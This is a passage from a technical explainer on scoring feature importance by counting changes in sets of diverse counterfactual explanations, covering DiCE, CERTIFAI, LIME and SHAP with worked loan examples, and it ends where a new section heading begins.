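# Feature importance scores from sets of diverse counterfactual explanations

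## Counterfactual explanations and why people summarise them

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a machine-learning model would have had to differ for the model to give a different output. An algorithm can usually find many of these for the same input. Since 2019 researchers have used sets of them to score the importance of each feature of the input. Features that change in more of the explanations get higher scores. The scores look like those from older, better-known methods but are calculated differently. It is not obvious how much of a score reflects the model and how much reflects the algorithm that found the explanations.

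Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave counterfactual explanations the form that most later work uses. In their opening example, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 a year, but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, trace the idea to a 2014 paper by David Martens and Foster Provost on explaining why software had put a document in a certain category.

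### One refused loan

Suppose the applicant earns £30,000, has held her job for two years and owes £10,000. The lender awards one point per £1,000 of income and five per year in the job, subtracts one per £1,000 of debt, and lends to anyone with 45 points or more. She scores 30, so the lender turns her down.

The lender's rule is a *classifier*, a procedure that sorts inputs into classes, here "approve" and "refuse". Income, years in the job and debt are its *features*. The *decision boundary* is the surface that separates the classes, here every combination worth exactly 45 points. Her original application is the *factual*. A *counterfactual* is a changed version of the factual that the classifier puts in a different class, and a candidate is *valid* if its class did change. An application with £45,000 of income and everything else unchanged is valid. One with no debt and everything else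 unchanged is not, because it reaches only 40 points.

People can explain a rule this short without a search algorithm, but neural networks are harder to explain. Even the small one that Wachter and colleagues trained on three features had 941 adjustable weights. An outsider can learn little by reading those weights, but can still feed the network altered inputs and observe the outputs.

### The search for the nearest change

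Among all the inputs that would get the desired output, Wachter and colleagues look for the one that differs least from the factual. As a formula:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the factual, $x'$ the candidate, $f(x')$ the classifier's numerical output for the candidate, and $y'$ the desired output. The squared term is a loss for missing the desired class, $d(x,x')$ is the distance from the factual, and $\lambda$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the distance. In practice the search solves for $x'$, then raises $\lambda$ and solves again until the output is close enough to $y'$. The search keeps the classifier's weights fixed and adjusts the input, which is the reverse of training a neural network.

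Everything then hangs on what "differs least" means, since pounds and years have no common unit. As a first choice Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes, each divided by a measure of how much that feature varies in the data:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation of feature $k$, which is the median of people's distances from the feature's median value. A change of a given size therefore adds less to the distance when the feature varies widely from person to person. If the median absolute deviation of income is £10,000, the applicant's extra £15,000 adds 1.5 to the distance. Minimising a sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

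### Many counterfactuals, and the trouble with one

A boundary contains many points, so a factual nearly always has many counterfactuals. The table gives four for the refused application, each bringing its score to exactly 45 points. The first scaling uses median absolute deviations of £10,000 for income, one year for time in the job and £5,000 for debt. The second uses £5,000, two years and £5,000. The lender's rule is the same in both.

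| Change to the application | Distance, first scaling | Distance, second scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Income up by £15,000 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Three more years in the job | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Debt cleared, income up by £5,000 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Debt cleared, one more year in the job | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The nearest counterfactual raises the applicant's income under the first scaling and her time in the job under the second, although the only difference is the population from which the lender took its units. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, make this objection with two competing lenders, one whose data equate a year of work with $5,000 of income and another whose data equate it with $10,000. They regard such units as somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's side, because the spread of a feature in the training data has no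 particular connection with how hard it would be for her to change it.

The effect also occurs in a real network. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance-exam score, and asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. One white student had a grade-point average of 3.1, an exam score of 39 and a prediction somewhat above average. With plain squared distance, and with race restricted to its two possible values, the counterfactual lowered the grade-point average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score, to 38.4. With the distance given above, the grade-point average stayed at 3.1 and the exam score fell to 34. Someone who saw only one of these counterfactuals would take either grades or the exam score to be what mattered for this student, depending on which distance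 was used.

A single counterfactual also omits some factors, and a reader can easily conclude that those factors did not matter. In the same experiment, the counterfactuals for the two black students in the sample changed their race to white, along with their exam scores, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. Wachter and colleagues take the changes of race as evidence that the network's treatment of those students depends on race. But they do not take a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged as evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts on which the decision depends. Similarly, debt lowers the applicant's score by ten points in the loan example, but the nearest counterfactual leaves debt unchanged under both scalings.

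Some omissions harm the person who relies on the explanation. Suppose the applicant does as the first row suggests and finds a job that pays £45,000. Her time in the job falls to zero, her total comes to 35 points, and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed in her old job for two years and got a raise of only £5,000, she would have reached 45. Barocas and colleagues describe this problem: an explanation that names income but not length of employment gives her no reason to protect the second while she improves the first. Their more serious worry is that a search for the easiest change may pass over a feature that nobody can change, such as race, even where the decision depended largely on it.

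The obvious remedy is to show several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues already allowed for this, since their search can find different answers when it is restarted from different random values. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) introduced DiCE in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. DiCE searches for the whole set at once and rewards differences among the counterfactuals. Their main concern was the applicant, who needs several routes to approval because the lender cannot know which ones she can take.

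An applicant can read a set of four counterfactuals, but an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats 10,000 applicants, with eight counterfactuals each, would have to read 80,000 altered applications. The auditor would prefer one number per feature.

### How LIME and SHAP score features

*Feature attribution* methods, which give each feature a single number, existed before anyone thought of getting that number from counterfactuals. Two of them are the usual points of comparison.

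Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It generates altered versions of the input, records the classifier's output for each, and gives more weight to versions close to the original. It then fits a simple linear model to these weighted results and reports the coefficients as the explanation. Formally, it picks the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates the classifier $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the input and $\Omega$ penalises complexity, for instance by capping the number of features. For the applicant's points total, LIME would recover the lender's weights of plus one per £1,000 of income, plus five per year, and minus one per £1,000 of debt. Most classifiers are not linear, and for those the linear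 fit holds only near the input. Ribeiro and colleagues state that a feature may matter locally but not globally, or the other way round.

Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output. The score for income is the difference between the output with the applicant's income and the output with a default value in its place, averaged over all combinations of the other features. The averaging matters because features can interact, and then the credit a feature gets depends on which others have already been removed, as Fernández-Loría and colleagues explain. Suppose the average applicant earns £40,000, has four years in the job and owes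 £5,000, and so scores 55 points. The refused applicant scores 25 fewer, and SHAP attributes 10 of those points to income, 10 to time in the job and 5 to debt. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one solution within their class of additive explanations has a certain set of desirable properties, including that the contributions add up to the output. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so in practice people approximate the scores. *Kernel SHAP*, the general-purpose approximation, uses a LIME-style regression. It assumes that the features are independent of each other, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out.

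For a plain points rule, the subtraction behind the SHAP division predates SHAP. US credit law has long required lenders to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the refusal, in practice no more than four. An official interpretation from 1985, which Barocas and colleagues quote, offers lenders two methods for finding these reasons. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, which uses the same subtraction. Barocas and colleagues observe that neither method refers to the decision boundary.

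The applicant might reasonably complain that she cannot tell from the numbers 10, 10 and 5 that £15,000 more income would get her the loan, or that clearing her debt would not. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the same point with a similar credit refusal, in which income and loan amount are the top two features by weight. The weights do not show whether changing one of these features would be enough, whether it would take both, or whether even both would fall short. Fernández-Loría and colleagues do not count this as a defect in LIME or SHAP, whose designers set out to explain a model's predictions, not the decisions someone makes with them.

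### Scoring features by what changes

To score features by how they would alter the decision, one can try to derive the scores from the counterfactuals themselves. Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) did this in a short passage of *CERTIFAI*. Their genetic algorithm, also called CERTIFAI, scatters random points on the far side of the decision boundary, keeps those closest to the factual, alters and recombines them, and repeats. They reasoned that the features the algorithm changes more often are more important to the model. They ran it on a neural network that predicts diabetes risk from eight features, using a dataset of 768 people, and counted how many times each feature changed. Body-mass index and glucose changed most often. The ranking resembled the one from XGBoost, a software library that builds its own model out of decision trees and reports which features that model relies on.

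This is a weak test of the idea. The resemblance was judged by eye from two bar charts, and XGBoost's importances describe a different model, so the agreement may show only that body-mass index and glucose predict diabetes. Another result in the same paper raises a problem for the count. For one person at high risk, a search with limits on the permitted values lowered glucose from 115 to 71. Without limits, it lowered body-mass index from 35.3 to 10.1, which Sharma and colleagues call infeasible. The count would go to glucose in the first case and body-mass index in the second, even though the network is the same.

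Barocas and colleagues group counterfactuals with the principal reasons of credit law as "feature-highlighting explanations", because both pick out a few features as deserving attention. Their contribution is mainly conceptual, and they propose no rule for turning counterfactuals into scores.

The three researchers behind DiCE and Divyat Mahajan studied this idea systematically in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan, Tan and colleagues, 2021), which credits both earlier papers with the suggestion. They scored features by how often each one changed in counterfactuals from DiCE and from their own implementation of the 2017 search. They then compared the results with LIME and SHAP on three income and credit datasets and on a hospital-admission model with 222 features. The rankings often disagreed, even between the two counterfactual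 methods.

Disagreement between rankings does not show which one is wrong, or that any of them is. Mothilal and colleagues argued in 2020 that counterfactuals have an advantage over explanations based on a simplified stand-in for the model, because each one shows what the model itself outputs for a specific input. That is true of each valid counterfactual, but a tally of them also depends on which ones an algorithm chose to include, using its own distance measure and limits. The tally is useful to an applicant or an auditor to the extent that it helps show which features the model's decision depends on, for this input or in general.

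## Generating the set: validity, proximity, diversity and sparsity

A tally of changed features can only contain changes that the search made, so any score depends on what the search looks for. In DiCE, Mothilal and colleagues expressed this as one quantity to minimise over a whole set of $k$ counterfactuals, $c_1,\dots,c_k$:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(\mathbf{K})$$

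The first term penalises counterfactuals that miss the desired class $y$. The second penalises distance from the factual $x$. The third subtracts a measure of diversity, so a set whose members differ from each other gets a lower total. The default weights are $\lambda_1=0.5$ for proximity and $\lambda_2=1$ for diversity. Mothilal and colleagues chose them from a grid of values by comparing the diversity and proximity of the resulting sets, without considering feature scoring.

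The search uses gradient descent. It starts all $k$ counterfactuals at random values and adjusts them together in at most 5,000 small steps that lower the total.

### Validity and proximity

For the first term DiCE uses a *hinge loss*, which falls to zero once the classifier is confident enough and stays there:

$$\max\bigl(0,\ 1-z\cdot\mathrm{logit}(f(c))\bigr)$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the desired class is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and the logit of a probability $p$ is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. For an applicant who wants class 1, the penalty is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and reaches zero at about 0.73. The loss therefore moves the counterfactual somewhat past the decision boundary and then has no further effect, whereas a squared or absolute error would keep moving it towards a probability of 1. Mothilal and colleagues report that with an absolute error the continuous features ran to their extreme values,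 and that the hinge loss prevented this. The choice of loss also affects which features change. Once one feature has reached the end of its range, a squared or absolute error can be reduced further only by changing the others.

A valid counterfactual in this sense describes one altered application, with the applicant's other features unchanged. She might prefer a set of new values guaranteed to change the decision whatever her other features were. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can provide such a set for every input and every classifier.

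For the distance in the second term, DiCE treats continuous and categorical features differently. For continuous features, it uses the 2017 distance, scaled by median absolute deviations, but averages over the features instead of summing. For categorical features, the distance is 1 if the category changed and 0 if it did not, again averaged. Mothilal and colleagues considered distances based on how common each category is, but saw no reason why these should match the difficulty of the change. Under their simpler rule, earning a doctorate, changing occupation and changing race each add the same distance.

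Another choice is how to weight continuous features against categorical ones. One of the 2020 datasets comes from the US census and has two continuous features, age and weekly hours, and six categorical ones. If the averages for the two kinds of feature are added with equal weight, a changed category adds 1/6 to the distance and a change of one median absolute deviation in age adds 1/2. The order is reversed in the open-source DiCE library that grew out of the paper, at least in its version for PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks. The code gives each category its own column of zeros and ones, so a changed category alters two columns and adds 2, while the same change in age adds 1. The first rule therefore favors changing categories, and the second favors modest changes to continuous features.

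### Diversity as a determinant

The matrix $\mathbf{K}$ has a row and a column for each counterfactual, and its entries are

$$K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

An entry is 1 when two counterfactuals are identical and shrinks towards 0 as they move apart. For two counterfactuals a distance $D$ apart, the determinant is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&\frac{1}{1+D}\\ \frac{1}{1+D}&1\end{pmatrix}=1-\frac{1}{(1+D)^2}$$

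This is 0 when they coincide, 0.75 when they are a distance of 1 apart, and always below 1. Most of the reward comes early:

| Distance $D$ between the two | Diversity | Gain in diversity per unit of extra distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

If any two counterfactuals are identical, the determinant is zero, however different the rest are. Counterfactuals in larger sets also have to be farther apart to get the same score. Ten counterfactuals that are all a distance of 1 from each other score about 0.01, and they would have to be about 9.4 apart to score 0.75.

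The determinant depends only on the distances between counterfactuals, regardless of which feature creates them or in which direction it changes. In an example from the library's DiCE guide, a network predicts that a 50-year-old man earns over $50,000. Of the four counterfactuals, two lower his age, to 23 and 17, and a third raises it to 62. A count of changed features would record age three times, even though these suggestions are very different.

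### How the loss can reward changing an ignored feature

Suppose the lender from the loan example also records the day of the month people apply, and gives it no points. Changing the day cannot affect validity, but it does affect the other two terms of the loss.

Take two counterfactuals a distance $D$ apart, both with the original day, and change the day in one of them by a small distance $e$. They are now $D+e$ apart, so diversity rises by about $2e/(1+D)^3$. The proximity term averages over two counterfactuals and has a weight of 0.5, so it rises by $0.25e$. The change lowers the total whenever

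$$\frac{2}{(1+D)^3}>0.25,\quad\text{that is, whenever } D<1$$

This is calculated from the published loss rather than measured, but it can be checked on the refused application. One counterfactual raises income by £15,000, and the other clears the debt and raises income by £5,000. They are 0.75 apart under the first scaling used earlier, with distances averaged over four features now that the day is included. Changing the day by one median absolute deviation in either counterfactual increases the distance to 1. Diversity then rises from 0.673 to 0.75, which lowers the loss by 0.077, while the proximity term raises it by 0.0625. The set with the irrelevant change therefore has the lower loss.

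The search might reach an even lower loss by changing features that the lender uses. If the second counterfactual instead adds three years in the job, the pair is 1.125 apart, changing the day no longer reduces the loss, and the loss is lower than for either version of the first pair. So changing ignored features can reduce the loss when the counterfactuals are close together, but the final set will not necessarily contain such changes.

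The limit of 1 applies to pairs of counterfactuals. With ten evenly spaced counterfactuals, changing an ignored feature in one of them never lowers the published loss, because the determinant of such a crowded set barely changes. If eight of the ten are far from all the others, the remaining two behave like a pair, with a limit of about 2.4.

The PyTorch code has another limit, because there DiCE sums distances instead of averaging them and divides only the proximity term by the number of columns. With $n$ columns, changing a feature that the network ignores improves the objective for a pair of counterfactuals as long as $D$ is below $2\sqrt[3]{n}-1$. The census data take up 29 columns, so the limit is about 5.1 on this summed scale. Two counterfactuals that differ in two categories are 4 apart, so the change improves the objective even for them.

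### Restoring small changes

Mothilal and colleagues deal with sparsity after the search rather than in the loss, because the number of features a counterfactual changes is not convex and so is awkward to minimise by gradient descent. They restore the original values of continuous features that changed by less than a threshold, one feature at a time, for as long as the class stays changed. Each feature's threshold is the smaller of its median absolute deviation and the 10th percentile of the non-zero distances from its median.

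This step undoes some of the irrelevant changes. A continuous feature that the model does not use can always return to its original value without affecting the class, so small changes to it are undone. The change of day in the loan example would remain, because it is a full median absolute deviation, which is not below the threshold. Changes to categorical features also remain, because the step does not alter them. On a mixed dataset, the step therefore reduces how often continuous features change relative to categorical ones.

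The step can also leave small changes that one would expect it to remove. One example in the 2020 paper is a borrower with an income of $69,996 who the classifier predicted would default. All four counterfactuals improve his loan grade from D to A or B, and all four change his income, to $61,477, $69,798, $83,280 and $130,572. In a plain count of changes, the cut of $198 and the rise of $60,576 carry the same weight.

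### The experiments of 2020

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four datasets: the census data, loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, German credit records, and the COMPAS data on reoffending by bail applicants. For each dataset they trained a neural network with one hidden layer, drew 500 test inputs, and asked for up to ten counterfactuals per input. They compared DiCE with two searches without a diversity term. One restarted the 2017 search from different random points, and the other minimised DiCE's loss with $\lambda_2$ set to zero.

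Nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, whatever the size of the set. The two other searches returned more duplicates and failures as the sets grew. COMPAS, with only five features, one of them continuous, was the hardest dataset. Neither of the other searches found more than six counterfactuals for any COMPAS input.

DiCE's sets were also more diverse, measured by the average distance between pairs. The largest gap was on LendingClub with ten counterfactuals, where diversity in the continuous features reached eleven times that of the alternatives. In the categorical features, the alternatives' diversity on LendingClub and the census data stayed close to zero because their counterfactuals nearly all had the same categories. DiCE's greater diversity came with lower proximity. Undoing the small changes recovered some proximity for the continuous features and left fewer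 features changed.

The near-zero figures matter for scoring features because they show that, without a diversity term, the search returns much the same counterfactual ten times. Counting features over ten near-copies is hardly better than using one counterfactual. With the term, pairs of counterfactuals differed in more of their continuous features on most datasets, although the loss does not count features. More features can therefore appear in the count when the set is diverse, but the experiments did not check whether the network relied on the extra features.

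They also tested how well someone could guess the network's behaviour near the factual from the counterfactuals alone. To simulate this person, they used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives any new input the class of the closest example, either the factual or one of the counterfactuals. They compared its guesses with the network's output at 1,000 random points inside each of several spheres around the factual. On the census data, with four counterfactuals and the smallest sphere, it scored 0.44 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. LIME's linear model scored 0.19. But counterfactuals from the searches without a diversity term did about as well as DiCE's. Diversity gave people more options, but in this test it added little information about where the boundary lies.

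### Other meanings of diversity

Distance between counterfactuals is only one way to define diversity. Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, classified 33 methods by what they vary. In 24 of them, including DiCE, the counterfactuals differ in their feature values. In others, the counterfactuals differ in the quality criteria they favour or the actions they recommend.

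Some methods that vary feature values directly affect the tally. One group of them divides the inputs into regions, such as age groups, and looks for one counterfactual in each. Age must then change in every counterfactual outside the applicant's own group, whether or not the classifier uses age. CADEX reruns its search, each time excluding the features it has already used. No feature can then appear in more than one counterfactual, so every feature that appears gets the same count, and the count doesn't preserve the order in which the search found them. DiCE doesn't exclude features this way, so an essential feature can change in every counterfactual in the set.

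Methods that vary the criteria keep several counterfactuals for the same factual, each with a different trade-off. One might be very close to the factual and another might change very few features. The tally then combines the results of several searches, and a feature that is easy to change under only one search's criteria gets a middling count. Diversity of actions can mean reaching different leaves of a decision tree, or raising a feature in one counterfactual and lowering it in another, which adds variety without bringing in new features.

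Laugel and colleagues also distinguish methods that explicitly aim for diversity from those that rely on randomness to produce it. CERTIFAI, the genetic algorithm used for the first count of changed features, belongs to the second group. Some of its counterfactuals may be nearly identical, so a feature may score highly partly because the search found the same solution several times.

### Random, genetic and KD-tree search

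Gradient descent needs a model whose output changes smoothly with its inputs, which excludes random forests and other models built from decision trees. For these, the library has three other generators that only need the model's output.

The random generator samples features independently, according to DiCE's *Generating counterfactual explanations with any ML model*. It presumably favours features for which a large part of the permitted range leads to the other class. It can also include irrelevant changes, as in an apparently unintended example in DiCE's introductory guide. The guide trains a random forest on the census data, but its preparation step passes only the six categorical features to the model, so age and weekly hours cannot affect the forest's output. Across 20 people, the random generator's counterfactuals still changed age 20% of the time and hours 19% of the time. They changed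 race and gender, which the forest does receive, 7.5% of the time each.

The genetic generator keeps a population of candidates ten times as large as the set it returns. It starts from the training records of the desired class that lie closest to the factual. For each feature, a new candidate has a 40% chance of taking the value from one parent, a 40% chance of taking it from the other, and a 20% chance of getting a new value. DiCE's source code draws the new value for a continuous feature from a range whose two ends are both the feature's minimum, so these mutations always produce the lowest permitted value.

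Its loss differs from the one in the 2020 paper too. The generator accepts a diversity weight, with a default of 5.0, but the loss contains only validity, proximity and sparsity, so raising the weight has no effect on which candidates are kept. The code removes exact duplicates, but near-duplicates can remain. Proximity covers only continuous features, so a change of category incurs only the sparsity penalty, which is 0.2 divided by the number of features. With eight features that is 0.025, however unusual the new category is. A change to a continuous feature incurs the same 0.025 plus its distance, so the loss penalises categorical changes less.

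DiCE's third generator uses a KD-tree, an index for finding nearby points quickly, to return the data points of the desired class that lie closest to the factual. Each counterfactual is therefore a combination of values that someone has had. But two people who differ in income usually differ in other ways too, so features that are correlated in the data tend to change together. If older applicants earn more, age will often change alongside income even when the model uses only income.

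### Adding plausibility

Newer generators aim for some of that realism without restricting the search to existing records. *DiPACE* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2025) keeps DiCE's determinant and adds two terms to the loss: the average distance from each counterfactual to its nearest neighbours in the data, which the paper calls plausibility, and the share of features that change. It also adds random noise when the search gets stuck. An extended version, DiPACE+, increases the penalty on any quality that misses a user-set threshold.

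The tests used 303 heart-disease records and 690 credit applications. On the plausibility score, where lower is better, DiPACE+ got 0.44 on the heart data and 0.35 on the credit data, compared with 0.96 and 0.69 for DiCE. DiPACE+ also produced more diverse sets on both datasets, but its counterfactuals were further from the factual than DiCE's, at 0.36 compared with 0.16 on the heart data and 0.18 compared with 0.12 on the credit data.

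In their comparison of different combinations of terms, adding plausibility increased the number of changed features. With proximity alone, the counterfactuals changed 23% of the features on the heart data and 19% on the credit data. With plausibility added, these figures rose to 36% and 26%. Adding diversity instead of plausibility left the heart figure at 23% and raised the credit figure to 23%. Plausibility probably has this effect because, as with the KD-tree, a counterfactual has to change several related features at once to resemble a real record. The exact numbers deserve some caution because they come from two small datasets and one random seed, and the paper gives the full method's plausibility on the credit data as 0.06 in one table and 0.35 in three others.

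The way a generator combines plausibility with the other aims also affects which counterfactuals it finds. Laugel and colleagues took one input from each of two datasets and looked for counterfactuals that were close to it and lay in a dense region of the desired class. They tried optimizing a weighted sum of the two aims, each aim with the other as a constraint, and each aim alone. The counterfactuals were scattered across the data, in regions with different decision boundaries. Two generators that are both described as balancing closeness and plausibility can therefore recommend different changes to the same applicant.

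### Limits on what may vary

Most generators let the user forbid some changes. In DiCE, one setting lists the features that may vary and another gives the permitted values for each. The guide shows the effect on a 29-year-old woman with a blue-collar job in the private sector, whom the forest places in the lower income class. With no limits, the two counterfactuals both move her to a government job; one also changes her marital status, and the other changes her education. When only education and occupation may vary, both counterfactuals change both features.

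Such limits make sense for someone who wants advice, since she cannot act on a suggestion to change her race or become younger. But they also affect the importance score, because a feature that is held fixed automatically gets a count of zero, and the search has to change the other features instead.

Filtering the set afterwards has a similar effect. On the census data, Mothilal and colleagues checked for counterfactuals that lowered a person's level of education, or raised it without raising their age. More than a third of the counterfactuals that changed education did one or the other. Removing them makes the advice more sensible but also removes many of the cases in which education changed the network's prediction.

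Sanderson and colleagues found that all five unrestricted counterfactuals for one refused applicant in the credit data changed the record of prior default, and they read this as a sign of its importance in reversing the decision. They then fixed prior default along with gender, ethnicity and citizenship, capped income, and allowed age and years of employment only to rise. The search still found five valid counterfactuals, and the number that changed the credit score rose from one to three. If a feature's importance is the number of counterfactuals that change it, prior default falls from the highest possible score to zero, even though the applicant and the network are the same.

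## Counting changes to score features, for one prediction or many

Most scores built from counterfactuals start with a count. Suppose a search has found $k$ counterfactuals, $c_1,\dots,c_k$, for a factual $x$. The *change frequency* of feature $j$ is the share of them in which that feature has a new value:

$$f_j(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\bigl[c_{ij}\neq x_j\bigr]$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ in the $i$-th counterfactual and $x_j$ is its original value. The bracket equals 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match.

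### One applicant, four counterfactuals

Suppose a lender records five features of each application: the applicant's income, debt and savings, and the loan's term and purpose. A search finds four counterfactuals for an applicant the lender refused.

| Counterfactual | Income | Debt | Savings | Term | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | changed | | | | |
| 2 | | changed | | changed | |
| 3 | changed | | changed | | |
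| 4 | | changed | | | |
| **Change frequency** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The five scores sum to 1.5, which is the average number of features that these counterfactuals change. The two figures are always equal, because both are the total number of changes divided by the number of counterfactuals. The scores are therefore not shares of a total, and income's 0.5 does not mean income accounts for half of the refusal. A generator that changed three features at a time would double the average score even if the lender's model stayed the same. Dividing the scores by 1.5 would turn them into shares and give income a third, but that share would no longer show how often income changed.

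The count also doesn't show which features changed together. Suppose the four counterfactuals had instead changed {income, debt}, {income, debt}, {savings} and {term}. All five scores would stay the same. But in the original set a higher income is enough to get the loan, while in the new one income never changes without debt.

Counting changes also loses the direction of each change, unless it is recorded separately. *A comprehensive interpretable machine learning framework for mild cognitive impairment*, a study of Alzheimer's diagnosis, counts how often each feature changes and colours the bars of its chart by whether the feature rose or fell overall. It uses only one counterfactual per patient for each pair of diagnoses, so a single patient's score for a feature can only be 0 or 1, and the count becomes informative only across many patients.

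### The 2021 score and the library's score

In the experiments in their 2021 paper, Mothilal and Tan calculated the change frequency for sets of one, two, four, six and eight counterfactuals and averaged the results. Each set size has the same weight, so the only counterfactual in the smallest set counts for a fifth of the score, and each one in the largest set counts for a fortieth. A feature that changes in the single counterfactual and in half of those in each larger set scores 0.6. If all 21 counterfactuals counted equally, it would score 0.52.

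DiCE's diversity term is constant for a set of one, so the search for a single counterfactual balances only validity and proximity, which favours the nearest changes. In larger sets, the diversity term brings in changes to other features, and Mothilal and Tan expected the most important feature to change less often as the sets grew. How often a feature changes is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the set.

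The DiCE library drops the averaging over sizes and sets a minimum instead. According to *Source code for dice_ml.explainer_interfaces.explainer_base* by InterpretML, the open-source project that maintains DiCE, a local score requires at least ten counterfactuals per input, and a global score also requires at least ten inputs. When the library runs the search itself, it checks the number of counterfactuals requested, not the number found. If a search for ten finds three, the local score comes from those three.

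If the search finds no counterfactuals for an input, the library leaves all of that input's local scores at zero, so a failed search looks the same as a finding that no feature matters.

The code counts a continuous feature as changed unless the old and new values are almost identical. With the default tolerance, a change of about 30 pence to an income of £30,000 counts. If the library has already restored slightly changed values to the originals, the code counts only the changes that remain.

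Ten is still a small number of counterfactuals. The worked example in InterpretML's *Estimating local and global feature importance scores using DiCE* happens to compute feature importance scores for the same man three times. He is a 37-year-old in sales who works 44 hours a week, and a random forest predicts that he earns over $50,000. Each run used the random generator and ten counterfactuals.

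| Feature | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Marital status | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Age | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Weekly hours | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Type of employer | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Occupation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Gender | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Education ties for first in the first run and for last in the third. Only the first run restored small changes, which may explain part of the difference. But the second and third runs had the same settings, and education's score still fell from 0.3 to zero between them.

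Chance alone could produce differences of this size. If ten counterfactuals are independent draws and a feature changes in 30% of them on average, its score has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3\times0.7/10}$, or about 0.14. Reducing that to 0.05 would take 84 counterfactuals. The independence assumption fits the random generator better than DiCE's gradient search, which chooses all the counterfactuals in a set together.

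The same example also contains an invalid counterfactual. One of the ten generated for a 17-year-old who works 20 hours a week is a 55-year-old professional who works 64 hours, but the output lists him in the same lower income class as the teenager. The library includes this case in its count because it does not check the class. Without it, occupation would score 0.22 for the teenager instead of 0.3.

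### Averaging over applicants or pooling their counterfactuals

An auditor needs a score for many applicants, and there are two simple ways to get one. The first averages the applicants' scores, as Mothilal and Tan do. The second pools all the counterfactuals and calculates one frequency, as the library does. For $n$ applicants, with $k_i$ counterfactuals for applicant $i$, the two formulas are:

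$$\text{average}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f_j(x_i)\qquad\qquad \text{pooled}=\frac{\sum_i k_i\,f_j(x_i)}{\sum_i k_i}$$

Averaging and pooling give the same scores when every applicant has the same number of counterfactuals. Suppose the lender also refused a second applicant, for whom the search found only two counterfactuals, both of which change only income. Income scores 0.5 for the first applicant and 1 for the second, so the average is 0.75. When the counterfactuals are pooled, four of the six change income, so its score is 0.67. Debt scores 0.25 by averaging and 0.33 by pooling.

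Averaging is right for questions about applicants because it counts each applicant once. If an auditor wants to know how much income matters for the people this lender refuses, the first applicant should not get twice the weight of the second just because the search found twice as many counterfactuals for her. When the question is about the counterfactuals themselves, pooling is right. For example, if the lender sends every counterfactual to the applicant as advice, the pooled figure is the share of that advice that involves income.

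Pooling has the statistical advantage of giving less weight to scores that are noisy because they rest on few counterfactuals. This helps if the number of counterfactuals found is unrelated to which features matter, but the two are often related. The search may have found only two counterfactuals for the second applicant because nothing except income could get her the loan.

If the search finds no counterfactuals for an applicant, neither method has any changes to count. The library's pooled score omits such applicants from both the changes and the total. But the library gives them local scores of zero, which an auditor who averages local scores by hand would include. A third applicant without counterfactuals would then lower the average for income from 0.75 to 0.5. A global score should therefore be reported with the number of applicants who have no counterfactuals.

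Another choice is whether to combine people from different classes. The global score in InterpretML's example covers ten people, five in the lower income class and five in the higher one. Education scores 0.13 overall, but it changed in 22% of the counterfactuals that moved someone into the higher class and in 4% of those that moved someone into the lower one. Five people per class is too few for the exact figures to be reliable, but the average describes neither group. For this reason, Maratea and Lugubre's *BoXoR-C* (January 2026) recommends analysing the two directions separately.

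### A threshold for changes that count

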